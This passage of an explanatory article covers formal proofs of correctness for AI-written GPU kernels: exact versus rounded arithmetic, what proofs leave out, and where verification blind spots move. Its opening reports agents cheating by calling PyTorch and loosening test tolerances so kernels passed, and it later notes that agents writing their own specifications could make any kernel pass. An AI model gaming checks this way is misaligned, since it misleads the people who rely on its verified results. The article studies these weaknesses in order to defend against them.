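Early on, the agents also cheated by writing programs that just called PyTorch and by adjusting the tolerances in test scripts so that their kernels passed. Kuiper itself has a loophole, the command admit(), which makes the verifier accept a step without proof. A text search for such commands now guards against this, though the researchers still use admit() for a few technical facts that would be tedious to prove.

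### Exact numbers and rounded ones

LARK treats every number as exact, and ProofWright's Rocq formulas mostly use integers or real numbers. Kuiper has exact floating-point statements for simple operations such as ReLU. (The paper gives their number as 14, but its list marks 22.) For other operations, it uses a relation written ≈. If the computed numbers f and g satisfy f ≈ x and g ≈ y, then f + g ≈ x + y, where x + y is the exact sum. The relation does not limit the size of the error.

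Ignoring rounding has the advantage that the theorem needs no tolerance, because the order of additions makes no difference with exact numbers. Martínez and Sorensen found that a textbook matrix-vector multiplication failed KernelBench's test with a difference of 53.5 from PyTorch. Summing more carefully, but otherwise using the same algorithm, cut the difference to about 0.03.

The disadvantage is that a kernel can be right in exact arithmetic and badly wrong on a GPU. Here are five versions of ReLU:

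| Kernel computes | Equals ReLU for real numbers | Equals ReLU in single precision | Random test with positive and negative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | no | no | fails |
| (x + \|x\|)/2 | yes | no, overflows above about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | passes |
| 0 if x < 0, otherwise x | yes | no, returns −0 for −0 | passes |
| (max(0, x) + 10¹⁰) − 10¹⁰ | yes | no, loses small numbers | fails |
| x if x > 0 or x is NaN, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | passes |

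The fourth kernel adds a number near 10¹⁰ and then subtracts it again. Neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size are 1,024 apart, so the kernel returns 0 for every positive input below 512. It can still be proved correct over the real numbers, where the addition and subtraction cancel exactly, but even the crudest random test would reject it.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) prove theorems about single-precision numbers themselves. Their system rejected the third kernel, which returns negative zero where the specification requires positive zero, and a softmax that ignored NaN. With Claude Opus 5, 22 of 30 kernels passed both this check and a safety check in VerCors. But a theorem about exact bits fixes the order of additions, which rules out many legitimate optimizations. The researchers also assume that the kernel and the reference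 use the same exponential function, because Lean has no exact description of the hardware's version.

*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) combines testing with proof. Agents rewrite a fast kernel as a simpler one and test that both give identical bits. They do the same for the reference, then prove in Kuiper that the two simpler versions compute the same function of real numbers. This worked for 11 of 14 KernelBench kernels, with a median time of 143 minutes. The method can handle fast kernels that verifiers can't yet process, but it relies on tests to connect them to the proof, so it doesn't guarantee correctness for every input.

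One of the three failures was a sigmoid that replaced the exponential with a polynomial approximation. The approximation error may be harmless, but the two functions differ over the real numbers, and the method can't allow a margin of error.

### What else the proof leaves out

LARK's theorems cover all ordinary values but only one set of array shapes per task. They exclude NaN and positive infinity, which many kernels in Shah and Shrestha's tests mishandled. The theorems also assume unlimited memory, so a kernel could write past the end of a real array without violating them.

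The proof applies to a model of the GPU, which may differ from the chip. The LARK team compared each operation in the model with a real GPU on random inputs, and found that they had defined one exponential instruction as eˣ when the hardware computes 2ˣ. Every proof that used the wrong definition would have been valid for the model but would not have shown that the kernel was correct on the hardware. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that produces the final machine code, or the running time, so a proved kernel must be timed as carefully as any other.

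A correctness proof also doesn't fix a bad task. KernelBench includes a softmax over a single number, which always gives 1, so a kernel that writes 1 everywhere is provably correct.

### Has the blind spot gone or moved?

The best argument that a proof removes the blind spot is that the false-accept rate stays at zero however many candidates an agent tries. This holds for every input the theorem covers, provided the theorem states the task correctly and the model is accurate. No ordinary test can guarantee this. The part that people must trust is also much smaller than the code. They can review one line about ReLU once and use it for every ReLU kernel that any agent writes.

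The best argument that the blind spot has moved is that an error in the theorem affects every candidate at once, and selecting for speed may favour kernels that exploit it. Less precise arithmetic is usually faster, and a theorem about real numbers doesn't account for rounding. A search that relied on LARK's proofs alone would therefore tend to favour kernels with poor rounding. Agents also write parts of the specification. In Kuiper they write the statement of what each kernel computes, and in ProofWright they choose the conditions under which a kernel is safe, such as a block of exactly 256 threads. If no launch could meet those conditions, any kernel would pass.

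The second argument describes current systems better, but the blind spot has moved to the specification, where it is easier to find. A specification is a short formula without thousands of threads, so a builder can run it. LARK's developers do this with their Lean version of each PyTorch module, comparing it with the original on random inputs. A single comparison at almost any input would expose x + |x|/2. LARK also proves that its starting conditions can be met. To check whether a theorem is too weak, a builder can try to prove it for a kernel known to be wrong, such as one that computes |x| instead of ReLU, and strengthen the theorem if the proof succeeds. The finished kernel still needs a numerical test for rounding error, which LARK runs separately from the proof.
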